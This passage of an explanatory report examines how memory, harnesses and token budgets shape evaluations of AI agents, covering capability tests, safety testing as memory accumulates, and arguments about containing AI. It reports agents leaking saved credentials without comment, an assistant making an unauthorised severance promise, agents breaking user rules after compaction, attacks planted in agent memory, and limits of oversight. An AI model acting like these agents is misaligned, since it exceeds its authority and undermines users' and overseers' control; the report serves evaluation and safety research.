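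Lawsen also asked models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they wrote it correctly, so their failure to list the moves isn't evidence that they didn't know how to solve the puzzle. But an interpreter carries out the moves when the program runs, so this test measures a different system from the one Shojaee and colleagues tested.

### A million steps without an error

The Tower of Hanoi with twenty disks requires 1,048,575 moves. To have an even chance of making them all correctly, a model needs an error rate of about ln 2 / 1,048,575 per move, or 6.6 in 10 million. At an error rate of 0.2% per move, it would have practically no chance.

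Meyerson and colleagues nevertheless solved this puzzle without an error in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025). They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model even then, and made each move a separate task:

1. The harness gives a fresh model call the rule, the current position and the previous move. The call returns the next move and the new position.
2. The harness repeats the request until one answer is ahead of every other by three votes. It discards answers that are too long or have the wrong format, since these are signs of confused reasoning.
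3. The harness passes the winning position to the next step.

If each vote is correct with probability p and all wrong votes agree, the correct answer is the first to lead by k votes with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). Suppose a single vote is wrong 0.2% of the time. With a lead of two votes, the error rate per move is about 4 in a million, and the whole run succeeds only 1.5% of the time. With a lead of three, the error rate is about 8 in a billion, and the run succeeds 99% of the time. A lead of three takes about three calls per move, or 3.2 million in total.

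The harness stores the previous move and the current position, which takes 32 bits for 20 disks, so the model does not have to retain anything between calls. If the other votes outnumber a mistaken one, the mistake is discarded and cannot affect later calls.

The calculation assumes that the votes are independent. If the model gets some position wrong more often than right, further votes make the wrong answer more likely to win, and one such position on the path is enough to make the run fail. The method also required the researchers to supply the rule and divide the task, and it required every move to have a single correct answer that the harness could match exactly. A coding agent's next edit rarely has one correct form, so the harness would need another way to decide which answers agree, such as running the same tests on each version.

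## Testing what a system can do when its memory can grow

A tester who tried GPT-4.1 mini without a harness would have concluded that it could not solve the million-move Tower of Hanoi, and a change to the software around the model would have overturned that conclusion. Findings about capability are more likely to hold up if the tester covers a range of memory conditions and reports where that range ended.

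### Naming the conditions and varying them

Six conditions determine what a system can remember during a test:

- **Window:** its length in tokens.
- **Compaction rule:** what the harness drops, summarizes or keeps, and at what length it starts to do so.
- **Stores:** which files or databases the system can write to, and what they contain at the start.
- **Tools:** what the system can run, search or call.
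- **Token budget:** how many tokens the system may use per attempt.
- **Sessions:** how many earlier tasks have left something in its memory.

The test then has five steps.

1. Record all six conditions, the version of the model and its reasoning setting.
2. Choose several levels for each condition that could change after release. The highest should be at least what users or attackers could soon have.
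3. Run the same tasks at every level and plot the score against the level.
4. Check whether the score is still rising at the highest level. If it is, that score is only a lower bound on what the system can do.
5. Report the level at which the test stopped and the reason, such as cost, a product limit or a lack of harder tasks.

Six conditions with three levels each give 729 combinations, which is usually too many to test. Changing one condition at a time from a common baseline takes 13 settings. A tester should add at least one setting with every condition at its highest level, because memory features can have a larger effect together than separately.

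A single long run can show how results vary with the token budget. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026), a comparison of security agents, applies lower budgets to finished runs. A solution found after 8 million tokens counts under a budget of 10 million but not under one of 5 million. This doesn't work for the context window or the compaction rule, because changing either one changes what the model reads and therefore what it does next.

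### GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based games on a grid. Players get no instructions and must work out the rules and goal by acting. The score, from 0 to 100%, compares the number of actions a player needs on each level with a human baseline. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the benchmark, published results for GPT-6 Astra under two harnesses in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

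The Standard harness keeps a text record of the game and the model's visible replies, but discards the model's private reasoning after each action. Under its instructions, the model may write down any information to carry forward. When the record passes 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest turns. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI's context management, which preserves the private reasoning between requests and summarizes long conversations.

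| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

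The two figures that news reports quoted, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different reasoning efforts. At equal effort, the gap is 36 points at "max" and 45 at "high". Astra scored 34 points more in the Provider Adapter with reasoning effort set to "none" than in the Standard harness at "max". Better memory made the runs cheaper, since the model did not have to work out each game again after every action.

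Small differences within a column mean little, because ARC Prize runs each setting only once. Its testing policy caps a run at $10,000, but every cost in the table is higher, so readers can't tell from the policy what spending limit applied to Astra.

OpenAI had found a similar effect with an earlier model. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness. When OpenAI retained its reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping turns, the model scored 38.3% and wrote about a sixth as many tokens.

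### Which memory feature made the difference

These comparisons change several things at once. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, separated these changes for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four of the games.

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Private reasoning returned | Mean score |
| --- | --- | --- | ---: |
| Dropped | Yes | No | 9 |
| Summarized | Yes | No | 63 |
| Summarized | No | No | 36 |
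| Summarized | No | Yes | 72 |

Summaries and notes together recovered 86% of the gap without any private reasoning. Removing the one sentence in the instructions that invited the model to make notes led to a 27-point drop. The drop might have been much smaller if the model had still had its earlier reasoning, but Lencevicius did not test that combination. The value of one memory feature can therefore depend on which others are present.

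The exact shares are uncertain because each game had one counted run per setting, and Lencevicius chose games on which the gap was already large. Two runs of one game in the Standard setting scored 58 and 18. Under the original rules for choosing which run to count, the same game's score with summaries alone would have been 71 instead of 18, and the mean in the third row would have been 50 instead of 36.

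A second experiment, with 200 episodes per setting, gives firmer evidence. In each episode, a model was given a fact, worked through routine steps until the fact had dropped out of its 24,000-token context window, and then needed the fact to choose correctly among ten options. GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost OpenAI model, succeeded in all 200 episodes when it could look the fact up again and in 15 (7.5%) when it could not, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing. Claude Haiku 5.5 succeeded in all 200 episodes with lookup and in none without it.

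The recall bound predicts these failures once a fact has left every readable store. The successes show that a benchmark will show no loss from a shorter window if agents can look everything up again. A memory test therefore needs tasks in which the agent sees some information only once or has to work it out along the way.

### What the two scores mean

ARC Prize reports the Standard score to compare models under the same minimal interface, and the Provider Adapter score to show how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize expects a future artificial general intelligence (AGI) to solve the games under the Standard conditions, and it does not claim that Astra is an AGI.

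OpenAI argues that retained reasoning and compaction should be the normal test conditions, because it trains its models with them and uses them in ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI benefits from the higher score, but its argument is sound if the test is meant to measure what users of those products will get.

Critics objected mainly to how people used Astra's 99.9% score. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including its own, compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The like-for-like increase is from 7.8% to 62.7%. TNW also quotes Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use "benchmaxxing" to mean repeating an evaluation under different conditions until the score improves.

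That criticism applies more to a harness built for the benchmark than to the Provider Adapter, which uses documented features that any developer can switch on. According to the technology site Noqta, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet makes the same distinction. Noqta also reports that Claude Opus 4.6, using a harness designed around particular public games, scored 97.1% on one game and 0% on another.

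A model's low score in one harness is poor evidence that systems built on it can't do better, even if that score is the right one for comparing models. Claude Opus 5's score was 30.16% at the time that Strands Agents, which makes an agent toolkit, reported 99.95% for the same model in its own harness. The higher score is a vendor's claim, and the difference may partly reflect easier games or tuning to the benchmark. But if the claim is roughly correct, 30% was far below the limit for systems built on that model.

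### Scores and the token budget

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has published the most detailed results on token budgets. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks, with budgets of 5 to 100 million tokens per attempt. In the main experiment, the harness replaced earlier text with a summary once the context passed 130,000 tokens, and the model could submit further answers after a wrong one.

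These budgets include both the tokens a model reads and those it writes. If the whole input counts toward the budget on every call, an agent with 100,000 tokens in context uses up 50 million in about 500 calls, while one with 10,000 in context can make about 5,000 calls. A token budget is hard to interpret unless the report also gives the size of the context window and the compaction rule.

AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports its cybersecurity results as time horizons at a success rate of 80% instead of 50%. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the best models' horizon from about 2 hours to about 14. The budget also affects estimates of progress, because the trend over the past year's models was about 60% steeper at the larger budget.

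In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, about 8% of tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. An attempt with the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average, so a single attempt is affordable, but a full set with repeats is expensive.

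A fixed token budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour and billions for a week. One simulated network attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. In AISI's runs of such attacks with a limit of 100 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview's performance was still rising when the test stopped.

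A test can also run out of difficult tasks. According to an AISI report on the earlier 2.5-million-token results, the longest task in AISI's set of narrow cyber tasks took 12 hours, and two models already had success rates near 100% on the longest tasks. If the set has not changed, the 14-hour horizon is an extrapolation. Longer tasks would make it more certain, but a larger token budget would not.

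More tokens do not always help. On HealthBench, a test of medical answers, every model stopped improving within the usual token budget. *Beyond Success Rate* found gains from larger budgets on an offensive security benchmark but no meaningful gain on a defensive one. AISI expects the largest gains where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. But McFadyen and colleagues warn that scores may also level off because of a turn limit or poor context management. A plateau therefore shows a limit of the system in that harness, which may not be a limit of the model.

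The same problem affects the time horizons on software tasks for which METR, a research organization, is known. AISI compared 211 METR tasks by the fewest tokens any agent had needed to solve them, and found that longer tasks needed more tokens, as in cybersecurity. A tight token budget would therefore shorten software time horizons too. But AISI also notes that METR's results suggest the gains from larger budgets may not continue at high budgets for all software tasks. Reports of a time horizon should include the token budget.

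### Tasks that share a memory are not independent

If a system keeps its memory from one task to the next, a single note can help with every later task, or spoil them all if it is wrong. The results then provide less information than the same number of independent results.

Suppose a tester runs 100 tasks in five separate histories. Each history starts with an empty memory and contains 20 tasks, and any two results from the same history have a correlation of 0.2. If v is the variance of a single result, the total for one history of m tasks has variance

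m·v + m(m − 1)·0.2·v = m·v·(1 + 0.2(m − 1)).

For independent tasks it would be m·v. With m = 20, the factor in brackets is 1 + 0.2 × 19 = 4.8, so the 100 tasks are equivalent to 100/4.8, or about 21, independent tasks. At a success rate of 50%, the standard error is 11 percentage points instead of 5.

Making the histories longer adds little precision. At the assumed correlation of 0.2 between tasks in the same history, five histories give no more precision than 5/0.2 = 25 independent tasks, however many tasks each one contains. Matching the precision of 100 independent tasks would take 24 histories of 20 tasks each. In practice, a tester has to estimate the correlation from how much results differ between histories.

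Resetting the memory before each task removes this source of correlation, but it also removes the accumulated experience that may be the point of the test. A larger token budget does not replace that experience. *Continual Learning in Transition* (Hou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that extra computation on one query usually leaves the system unchanged afterwards.

### When to reset the memory

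The choice depends on which system the claim is about.

- **Reset before every task** if the claim concerns a new installation, or a service that wipes its memory between users.
- **Test from saved copies** if people will use a system that has been running for some time. The tester saves the memory after, say, 0, 10 and 100 sessions and restores the same copy before each test task. One task then cannot affect the next, but each copy still represents only one history, so the test needs several.
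- **Let the memory run on** if the question is how fast the system improves. The tester plots the score against the number of earlier tasks, using many histories.

Comparing an agent with a stateless baseline, the same agent without stored memory, shows how much of the result comes from experience. *Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) combined a running test, saved copies and this baseline. The system had to infer the rules of 25 grid puzzles, each of which appeared eight times with a different input. Every demonstration it requested and every wrong answer carried a penalty. Afterwards, the researchers froze the system and tested it on new inputs for the same puzzles and on 100 puzzles it had not seen.

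The table shows how much less each system spent than it did without memory. GLM-5.3 Flash and the smaller Qwen3.5-9B are language models, and the agent harness lets them store notes and programs.

| System | Saving on familiar puzzles | Saving on new puzzles |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| GLM, agent harness as shipped | 12% | 0% |
| GLM, agent harness with expert guidance | 74% | 7% |
| GLM, automatic replay of old demonstrations | 44% | −2% |
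| Qwen, agent harness as shipped | −1% | −1% |
| Qwen, weights trained to imitate GLM | 57% | 29% |

The harness as shipped saved less than replaying old demonstrations. GLM wrote down a rule for every puzzle, but the harness showed it only six stored entries at a time and chose them before receiving the next puzzle. It showed the model the right rule on 40 of 154 occasions. The expert guidance was to write a program for each puzzle, check it against the demonstrations, save it and reuse it.

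A tester who tried only the shipped harness could have reported that memory barely helps this agent, but better instructions would have reversed that result. Any test of accumulated experience should therefore include a serious attempt to make the memory useful.

On new puzzles, only changing the weights produced a saving clearly above zero. Before training, Qwen solved 18 of the 100 new puzzles in the harness, and afterwards it solved 47 to 52. Part of that gain came from learning to use the harness, and the method needed a stronger model as a teacher. The models were fairly small and the puzzles came from the easiest of the three ARC sets, so frontier models may make better use of their notes.

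One history is not enough to tell whether a saving is real. GLM's 12% saving on familiar puzzles in one history could have been chance, but over three runs its saving was 25%, well above zero.

### What the rules ask of evaluators

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, covers some of these conditions. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter commit to state-of-the-art elicitation, a serious effort to bring out what a model can do. Examples in the Code include adapting test-time compute, scaffolding (the harness) and tools. The elicitation should also match what realistic misusers could achieve and the context in which the model is expected to be used. If the product has persistent memory, a test without it would seem to fall short of this.

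Developers make similar commitments in their own frameworks. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI aims to approximate the full capability an adversary could extract from a model, using the best scaffolds available at the time.

Neither document sets a token budget or a number of sessions, or defines when a curve counts as flat. AISI is trying to fill part of this gap with "minimum informative budgets", which it sets by checking whether more compute still lets a model complete harder tasks. The same check would work for the number of sessions.

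### How to word an inability claim

A claim that a system cannot do something should state the bound, the resource on which the bound rests and the changes that would reopen the question. For a claim based on tests, the wording could be:

In this harness, the model solved none of 60 tasks that each take an expert about 20 hours. It had one attempt per task and started each with an empty memory. Each attempt allowed 50 million tokens, with a 200,000-token window, summaries at 130,000 tokens, and a command line without internet access. Under these conditions, the model's success rate on such tasks is below 5%, with 95% confidence. This result depends on the token budget and the lack of persistent memory. Scores on shorter tasks were still rising at 50 million tokens, where we stopped because of cost. The success rate would need to be measured again for a new model, a larger budget, memory that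 survives between tasks, or better instructions for using files.

The 5% figure holds only if the trials are independent. If the 60 tasks had come from three histories, with 20 tasks each and the correlation of 0.2 used above, they would provide only as much information as about 12 or 13 independent tasks, and the upper limit would be roughly 21%.

For a claim based on a proof, the wording can be shorter:

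After this system replaces a text with a 10,000-token summary, it can recover at most 170,000 bits of information about that text. This limit follows from the length of the summary and the size of the vocabulary, and it assumes the system has no other storage. The system might recover more with a longer summary, a file it can write to, or access to the original text.

A better model with the same vocabulary would reopen the claim about 20-hour tasks, but not the one about the summary.

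## Testing safety as memory accumulates

Safety testers, like those who test ability, must choose what memory an agent has during a test. If the agent starts every task with an empty memory, testers can expect it to treat the same request in much the same way next month. Once it keeps notes between tasks, its behavior also depends on those notes, so a single-session test shows only how it behaves with the memory it had that day.

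*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents with persistent state, describes the older safety argument that an agent behaves well if its current prompt is clean and its current tool calls are authorized. Stored state undermines this argument, because a saved login may still open an account after the user wanted access to end, and an old summary may outweigh fresh evidence.

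Nobody can test every memory state. A notes file of 1 MB has 2^8,000,000 possible contents, and an agent that adds a note after each of 4,000 tasks passes through 4,000 of them in an order nobody knows in advance. A tester can only check a sample of the states the agent passes through, and has to separate the effect of the memory from the effects of everything else that changes.

### Why a plot over time misleads

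In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) ran an email agent on the 1,867 emails, dated January 2000 to August 2001, in the mailbox of one employee of the energy company Enron. The agent's total number of unsafe replies rose as it worked through the emails, whether or not it had a memory.

A running total of mistakes can never fall, so only its slope is informative, but here the slope is misleading too. Al-Tawaha and colleagues explain that the number of emails surged and their topics grew more sensitive as the collapse approached, which gave any agent more chances to make a mistake.

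The difference between the two curves can make memory seem to become more dangerous when only the mail has changed. Suppose an agent with memory fails on 10% of emails about layoffs, however much its memory holds, an agent without memory fails on 5% of them, and neither fails on other emails. If emails about layoffs grow from 10% of the mail to 50%, the gap between the agents' overall failure rates widens from 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points.

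### Frozen memory and fixed probes

Al-Tawaha and colleagues therefore keep the test requests fixed and vary only the memory:

1. They empty the memory and replay the first part of an ordinary stream of work.
2. They freeze the memory and give the agent 40 fixed requests, called probes, in read-only mode.
3. They run each probe again on a stateless baseline with the same model and settings.
4. They count a violation as memory-induced if the reply with memory is unsafe, the reply without it is safe, and the unsafe content matches something the agent retrieved.
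5. They repeat the test with a longer part of the stream, in steps of 200 interactions.

If 4 of the 40 probes fail in this way after 200 interactions and 12 fail after 2,000, the failure rate has risen from 10% to 30%. The requests are the same both times, so they cannot have caused the rise.

The count leaves out probes on which both replies are unsafe, even if memory made one of them worse. Testing in read-only mode also can't show whether an agent in normal use would save a wrong answer and rely on it later. The main text makes the stateless run part of the definition, but an appendix describes it as an optional check.

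### Eight designs in three offices

The researchers tested office assistants in three scenarios. One used the Enron mail, and the other two used synthetic streams of about 4,000 interactions each, one for a medical practice with 13 overlapping patient stories and one for a university registrar over six semesters. The registrar stream includes students with deliberately similar names, such as Michael Johnson and Michelle Johnston, so it has more chances for confusion than most offices.

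They compared eight memory designs:

| Design | What it stores | What it returns to the model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full Memory | Every interaction | Everything, in order |
| Short-Term Memory | A fixed number of recent interactions | The most recent ones |
| Long-Term Memory | Every interaction | Those most similar to the request |
| Generative Agents | Interactions and reflections on them | A selection by recency, importance and similarity |
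| MemoryBank | Summaries of blocks of time | Similar summaries |
| Self-Controlled Memory | Every interaction with its own summary | Similar items, often as summaries |
| MemGPT | Recent text, archives and running summaries | Similar items from each layer |
| MemTree | A tree of summaries | Items on similar branches |

Violations generally became more frequent as the memory grew. MemTree, Self-Controlled Memory, Generative Agents and Long-Term Memory showed the largest increases and reached about 30% to 50% on the synthetic streams. The rate for Short-Term Memory stayed roughly flat, often at 10% to 20%. On the Enron mail, rates were between 5% and 15%, with the same trend and a similar ranking of designs. With 40 probes, a rate of 30% has a standard error of about 7 points, so small differences between designs could be due to chance.

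To check whether the order of the interactions could also have caused the rise, Al-Tawaha and colleagues first shuffled the stream in blocks of 50, which largely preserved the upward trend. When they then shuffled every interaction separately, several designs still became less safe with more memory, but MemTree's rate dropped substantially. The amount and kind of stored content therefore seem to matter most, while order matters for some designs.

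The researchers link the steeper increases to searching far back in the memory and to returning summaries. The evidence for searching far back is better. Long-Term Memory returns no summaries, yet it was among the designs with the largest increases. The researchers name Generative Agents as a design that often returns summaries, but in their appendix they rate it at only 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1.

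### One violation from start to finish

Al-Tawaha and colleagues divide each failure into a precondition, a trigger and a violation. In one example, an assistant has processed two legitimate emails about severance pay. One says employee A will receive £15,000, and the other says employee B will receive £25,000.

- **Precondition:** The memory software merges the two emails into a note that severance payments for European staff are £15,000 to £25,000. Neither email said this about European staff in general.
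- **Trigger:** Employee C asks what severance to expect. This is an innocent question, but it matches the note, so the software retrieves it.
- **Violation:** The assistant replies that C will receive £20,000. The company has never decided this, so the assistant has made a commitment that it had no authority to make.

Testing the assistant on the day it was installed would have missed this failure, because the note did not exist yet. Checking each email separately would have missed it too.

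### Checking the judge

A language model, Claude Sonnet 3.5, classified the office assistants' replies as safe or unsafe. The researchers compared its labels with a human annotator's on 855 pairs of replies, each with one reply generated with memory and one without. About 91% of the memory-induced labels matched.

That figure overstates the judge's reliability, because most pairs contained no memory-induced violation. The judge labeled 161 pairs as violations, and the human agreed with only 81 of them. The judge caught every violation the human found. The reported rates are therefore upper bounds, as the researchers acknowledge. On the registrar stream, only 29% of the judge's positive labels were right, so a reported rate of 40% there might correspond to a true rate of about 12%.

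Al-Tawaha and colleagues argue that these errors raise every point on the curves equally and so cannot create an upward trend. But in their own data, the judge wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe replies written without memory (35 of 772) and 16.5% of those written with memory (112 of 678). In some cases it flagged a reply for revealing retrieved information that the reply never mentioned. If more retrieved text leads to more such errors, the judge may have produced part of the trend.

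A second experiment avoided the problem because it needed no judge. It used OpenClaw and SecLaw, two platforms for agents that work on the user's own computer and keep their memory in text files. The researchers put unique fake credentials on the computer and searched the agent's replies, files and tool calls for them. Each of the 20 probes was a plausible developer task for which the agent had earlier saved an unsafe routine. Before each probe, the researchers added 0, 5,000, 10,000 or 20,000 tokens of unrelated, harmless developer work to the memory.

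In all seven combinations of model and platform, the agents exposed credentials more often when their memory was fuller. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the steepest increase and Claude Opus 4.6 the smallest. GPT-5.4 leveled off at 10% (2 of 20 probes) on OpenClaw but reached 30% (6 of 20) on SecLaw. No agent pointed out the unsafe behavior.

These counts are small, but the upward trend no longer depends on a judge's opinion. It is unclear whether the amount of text or its subject caused the trend. The added text often dealt with configurations and services, which may make handling credentials look routine. Repeating the test with the same amount of text on an unrelated subject, such as gardening, would help separate the two explanations.

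### Probes chosen because they fail

Al-Tawaha and colleagues used two sets of benign requests as probes. They drew the base set at random and limited the hard set to requests on which at least one memory design had produced a violation in a pilot run. The hard set makes differences easier to see, but its violation rates are a poor estimate of how often an agent fails in practice.

If one ordinary request in 50 resembles the hard probes, and the agent fails on 40% of those and on nothing else, it fails on 0.8% of ordinary requests. The base set showed the same upward trend at lower rates. Even these lower rates are not deployment rates, because another office would have different requests and records.

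### Spotting a violation before the reply

A memory-induced violation can happen only after the agent retrieves something unsuitable, so software can check the retrieved items before the model writes anything. The researchers built a detector that compares the people and details in the request with those in the retrieved items. It also uses the items' age, number of sources and similarity to the request. If it predicts a violation, the harness can remove the suspect items, have the model answer without memory, or ask for verification.

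The detector caught 97.0% of violations on the medical stream and 98.4% on the registrar stream. Its F1 scores, which combine recall with precision, were only 0.692 and 0.573. These scores imply that roughly 46% of its warnings on the first stream and 60% on the second were false alarms. The labels used to score it also relied on the same judge and were often wrong. The detector could work as a first filter, but an operator who blocked every flagged item would lose much of the memory's benefit.

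Zhao, Zhang and colleagues similarly report in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* that experience from benign tasks alone can make agents less safe in high-risk situations. They attribute this to the experience being mostly a record of how to carry out tasks, which reinforces acting over refusing.

### Rules lost in compaction

An agent can also become less safe by losing text. Suppose a user tells an office agent never to email anyone outside the company, and the agent refuses when the user asks it to send a contract to an outside lawyer. Hours later, the harness compacts the conversation into a summary that covers the work but omits the rule. If the user asks again, the agent may send the contract.

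*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested nine rules on seven models. Each session contained a rule, a long stretch of harmless work and then a request that would break the rule. With the full conversation in view, no model broke a rule. After one compaction, models broke the rule in 30% of cases, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. In sessions that never contained a rule, models carried out the request 47% of the time.

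Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 points for general safety norms, such as protecting a customer's social security number. Models learn in training to refuse requests that violate general norms, whereas a company's spending limit exists only in the text. A safety test that covers only general norms would therefore miss most of the increase in violations.

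Two further experiments show that the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke a rule in an uncompressed conversation of 5,900 tokens. It broke rules 60% of the time when given a summary that left the rule out, and the rate returned to zero when Chen put the rule back into the same summary. Chen also tested models on summaries written by other models. Violation rates across the three models tested were 7% to 13% with GLM's summaries and 33% to 93% with DeepSeek's, which led GLM to break the rules 53% of the time. A safety result for one model may therefore not hold if the harness uses another model to write the summaries.

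Chen's summaries were deliberately short. As the limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule dropped from 88% to 23%. Violations also rose with repeated compaction, from 0% before the first round to 78% after the fourth.

The longer summaries that real harnesses allow can still omit rules. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) tested frontier models in OpenCode, a widely used coding harness. In one benchmark, the agent had to rebuild a program from scratch under three rules: no copying the original, no using the internet and no building on the original's code. On average, the first summary left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. Each rule takes up only a few dozen tokens, far fewer than a summary can hold, so lack of space probably doesn't explain the omissions.

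Tests of ability can miss the loss of a user's rules during compaction. Salle and colleagues varied the point at which the harness compacted the context, from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens, and the scores of models with million-token windows barely changed. An agent that forgets its progress can reread its files, but it can't recover a rule that the user stated only in conversation once a summary omits it. In records of real coding sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what not to touch about six times as often as they dropped descriptions of what to build. *CompAct-Bench* (2026) scores compaction by whether the agent can still complete its task, so a summary could get a perfect score while omitting every rule the task does not depend on.

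Operators can prevent much of this loss by keeping rules out of the text that the harness compacts. When Chen's harness reinserted the exact rule after each compaction, using about 47 tokens, violations fell to zero. In a separate test, agents with reinserted rules still completed 99% of permitted actions. Rules in the system message, which many harnesses preserve, also survived. Both methods require someone to write the rule down, so they do not protect implicit understandings between the user and agent.

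The frozen-memory method also suits this problem. A tester can state several rules at the start, save the agent's context after the first, fourth and tenth compactions, and give each saved copy the same forbidden and permitted requests. Comparing the results with runs where the rules are in full view and runs with no rules shows how much of the rules' effect remains.

### Refusals in long contexts

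An operator could avoid compaction by letting the context grow, but a longer context may change how the model responds to harmful requests. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) states that refusal rates shift by 30% to 70% beyond 100,000 tokens. The paper it cites, *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025), has more mixed results than this range suggests.

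Hadeliya and colleagues tested four models on harmful tasks that require tools, and most of the comparisons included up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text.

| Model | Refusals as the context grew |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1-nano | Rose from about 5% to about 40% at 200,000 tokens |
| Grok 4 Fast | Fell from about 80%, to about 10% or about 40% at 200,000 tokens |
| GPT-5 | Stayed very high |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Fell slightly at first, then jumped near the end of its window |

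The same paper gives both figures for Grok 4 Fast, about 10% in the abstract and a halving of the rate in the results section. The 30% to 70% range therefore seems to describe percentage-point changes for two of the four models, whose rates moved in opposite directions.

A change in refusal rate also does not always mean a corresponding change in harm. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast could no longer complete even harmless tasks, so its lower refusal rate did not mean it carried out more harmful ones. GPT-4.1-nano's score on harmless tasks fell from 80% to 40%, and Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals.

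The main tests used random tokens placed after the task, which hardly resemble an agent's working history. Performance fell less for GPT-4.1-nano when the text was coherent, and for both models tested when the random text came before the task. The tests also used only the easiest version of each task, and the models date from 2025. The results give good reason to test refusals at several context lengths, but they don't provide a figure for current agents. Testers would also need to measure harmless tasks at the same lengths to tell a change in caution from a general breakdown.

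### What the benchmarks cover

People can also tamper with an agent's memory deliberately, and safety benchmarks pay more attention to such attacks than to failures in ordinary use. Li and colleagues reviewed 40 benchmarks for agent safety and found that they focus disproportionately on risks imposed from outside rather than risks that arise within the agent. They also ran twelve models on four of the benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models similarly, so a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on another.

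*HarnessSafe* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers an unusually wide range of stores. Its 328 cases, run in seven harnesses, include memories, reusable skills, tools, session summaries, messages to sub-agents and shared files. Each system received a score out of 100, with higher scores for stopping attacks earlier. The scores depended heavily on the combination of model and harness. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 62.3 in OpenAI's Codex CLI but 39.4 in Anthropic's Claude Code.

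Every case in *HarnessSafe* starts with content that an attacker has influenced. In 279 of the cases, replacing that content with clean content reduced the violation rate from 25.8% to 0.4%. Each case checks only for the violation its attacker intended, so this result does not show that clean memories are safe. The benchmark would not cover the severance example, in which everyone acted in good faith.

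A few benchmarks do test memories that nobody has tampered with. Guo, Guo and colleagues found in *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* that harmless personal memories can lead a model to treat a harmful request as legitimate. *PerMemSafe* tests whether agents notice when something they learned in a long conversation makes an otherwise safe answer dangerous for that user. For example, advice on fasting may be harmless in general but dangerous for someone who has mentioned an eating disorder. The best agent gave safe answers only about half the time.

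Benchmarks still do little to test how AI systems correct or delete stored information. Ding and colleagues classified 435 works on agents with persistent state and found that the research focuses more on accumulating and retrieving information than on governing, recovering or removing it. They propose a test protocol, AOEP-v0, that scores whether an agent changes and repairs its stored state correctly, but they have only piloted it so far.

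A fact can remain in a summary after the original note is deleted, which makes deletion harder to test than it looks. In the severance case, deleting the two emails would leave the merged note in place. A tester would have to delete the emails, freeze the memory and ask employee C's question again.

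## Using limits on memory to keep a system under control

A test with frozen memories covers only the memory states the tester saved. An overseer can also restrict the memory itself, hoping to prove something about every state the memory can reach, or at least to keep it small enough for a person to read.

### Why no program can certify every other program

The halting problem is to determine whether a given program, run on a given input, will ever stop. Turing and Church proved independently that no program can do this correctly in every case. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016; published in a journal in 2021) applies this result to safety.

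Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will harm people. For any program T and input I, we could write a new program that runs T on I in isolation and then does something harmful. The new program would cause harm only if T stops, so we could use the checker to find out whether T stops on I. No program can determine this for every T and I, so the checker cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues also cite Rice's theorem, which covers every property of a program's behavior that some programs have and others lack. No program can decide such a property for all programs. One such property is never emailing anyone outside the company.

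The proof rules out a checker that always finishes and is right about every program. Yampolskiy (2020) points out in *On Controllability of AI* that the result holds "only for arbitrary programs". An overseer can work without such a checker. A cautious checker could refuse the program in the proof because it contains a harmful command, without working out whether T stops. If T runs forever, the checker has blocked a harmless program, and the work that program would have done is lost.

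Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricting the programs but rejected the idea. Formal verification, which proves that software has a desired property, works for tasks such as train scheduling, where both programs and inputs are narrow. They argue that a superintelligence, by contrast, would need a Turing-complete language and would take the state of the world as its input. The theorem does not depend on this assumption about what people will build.

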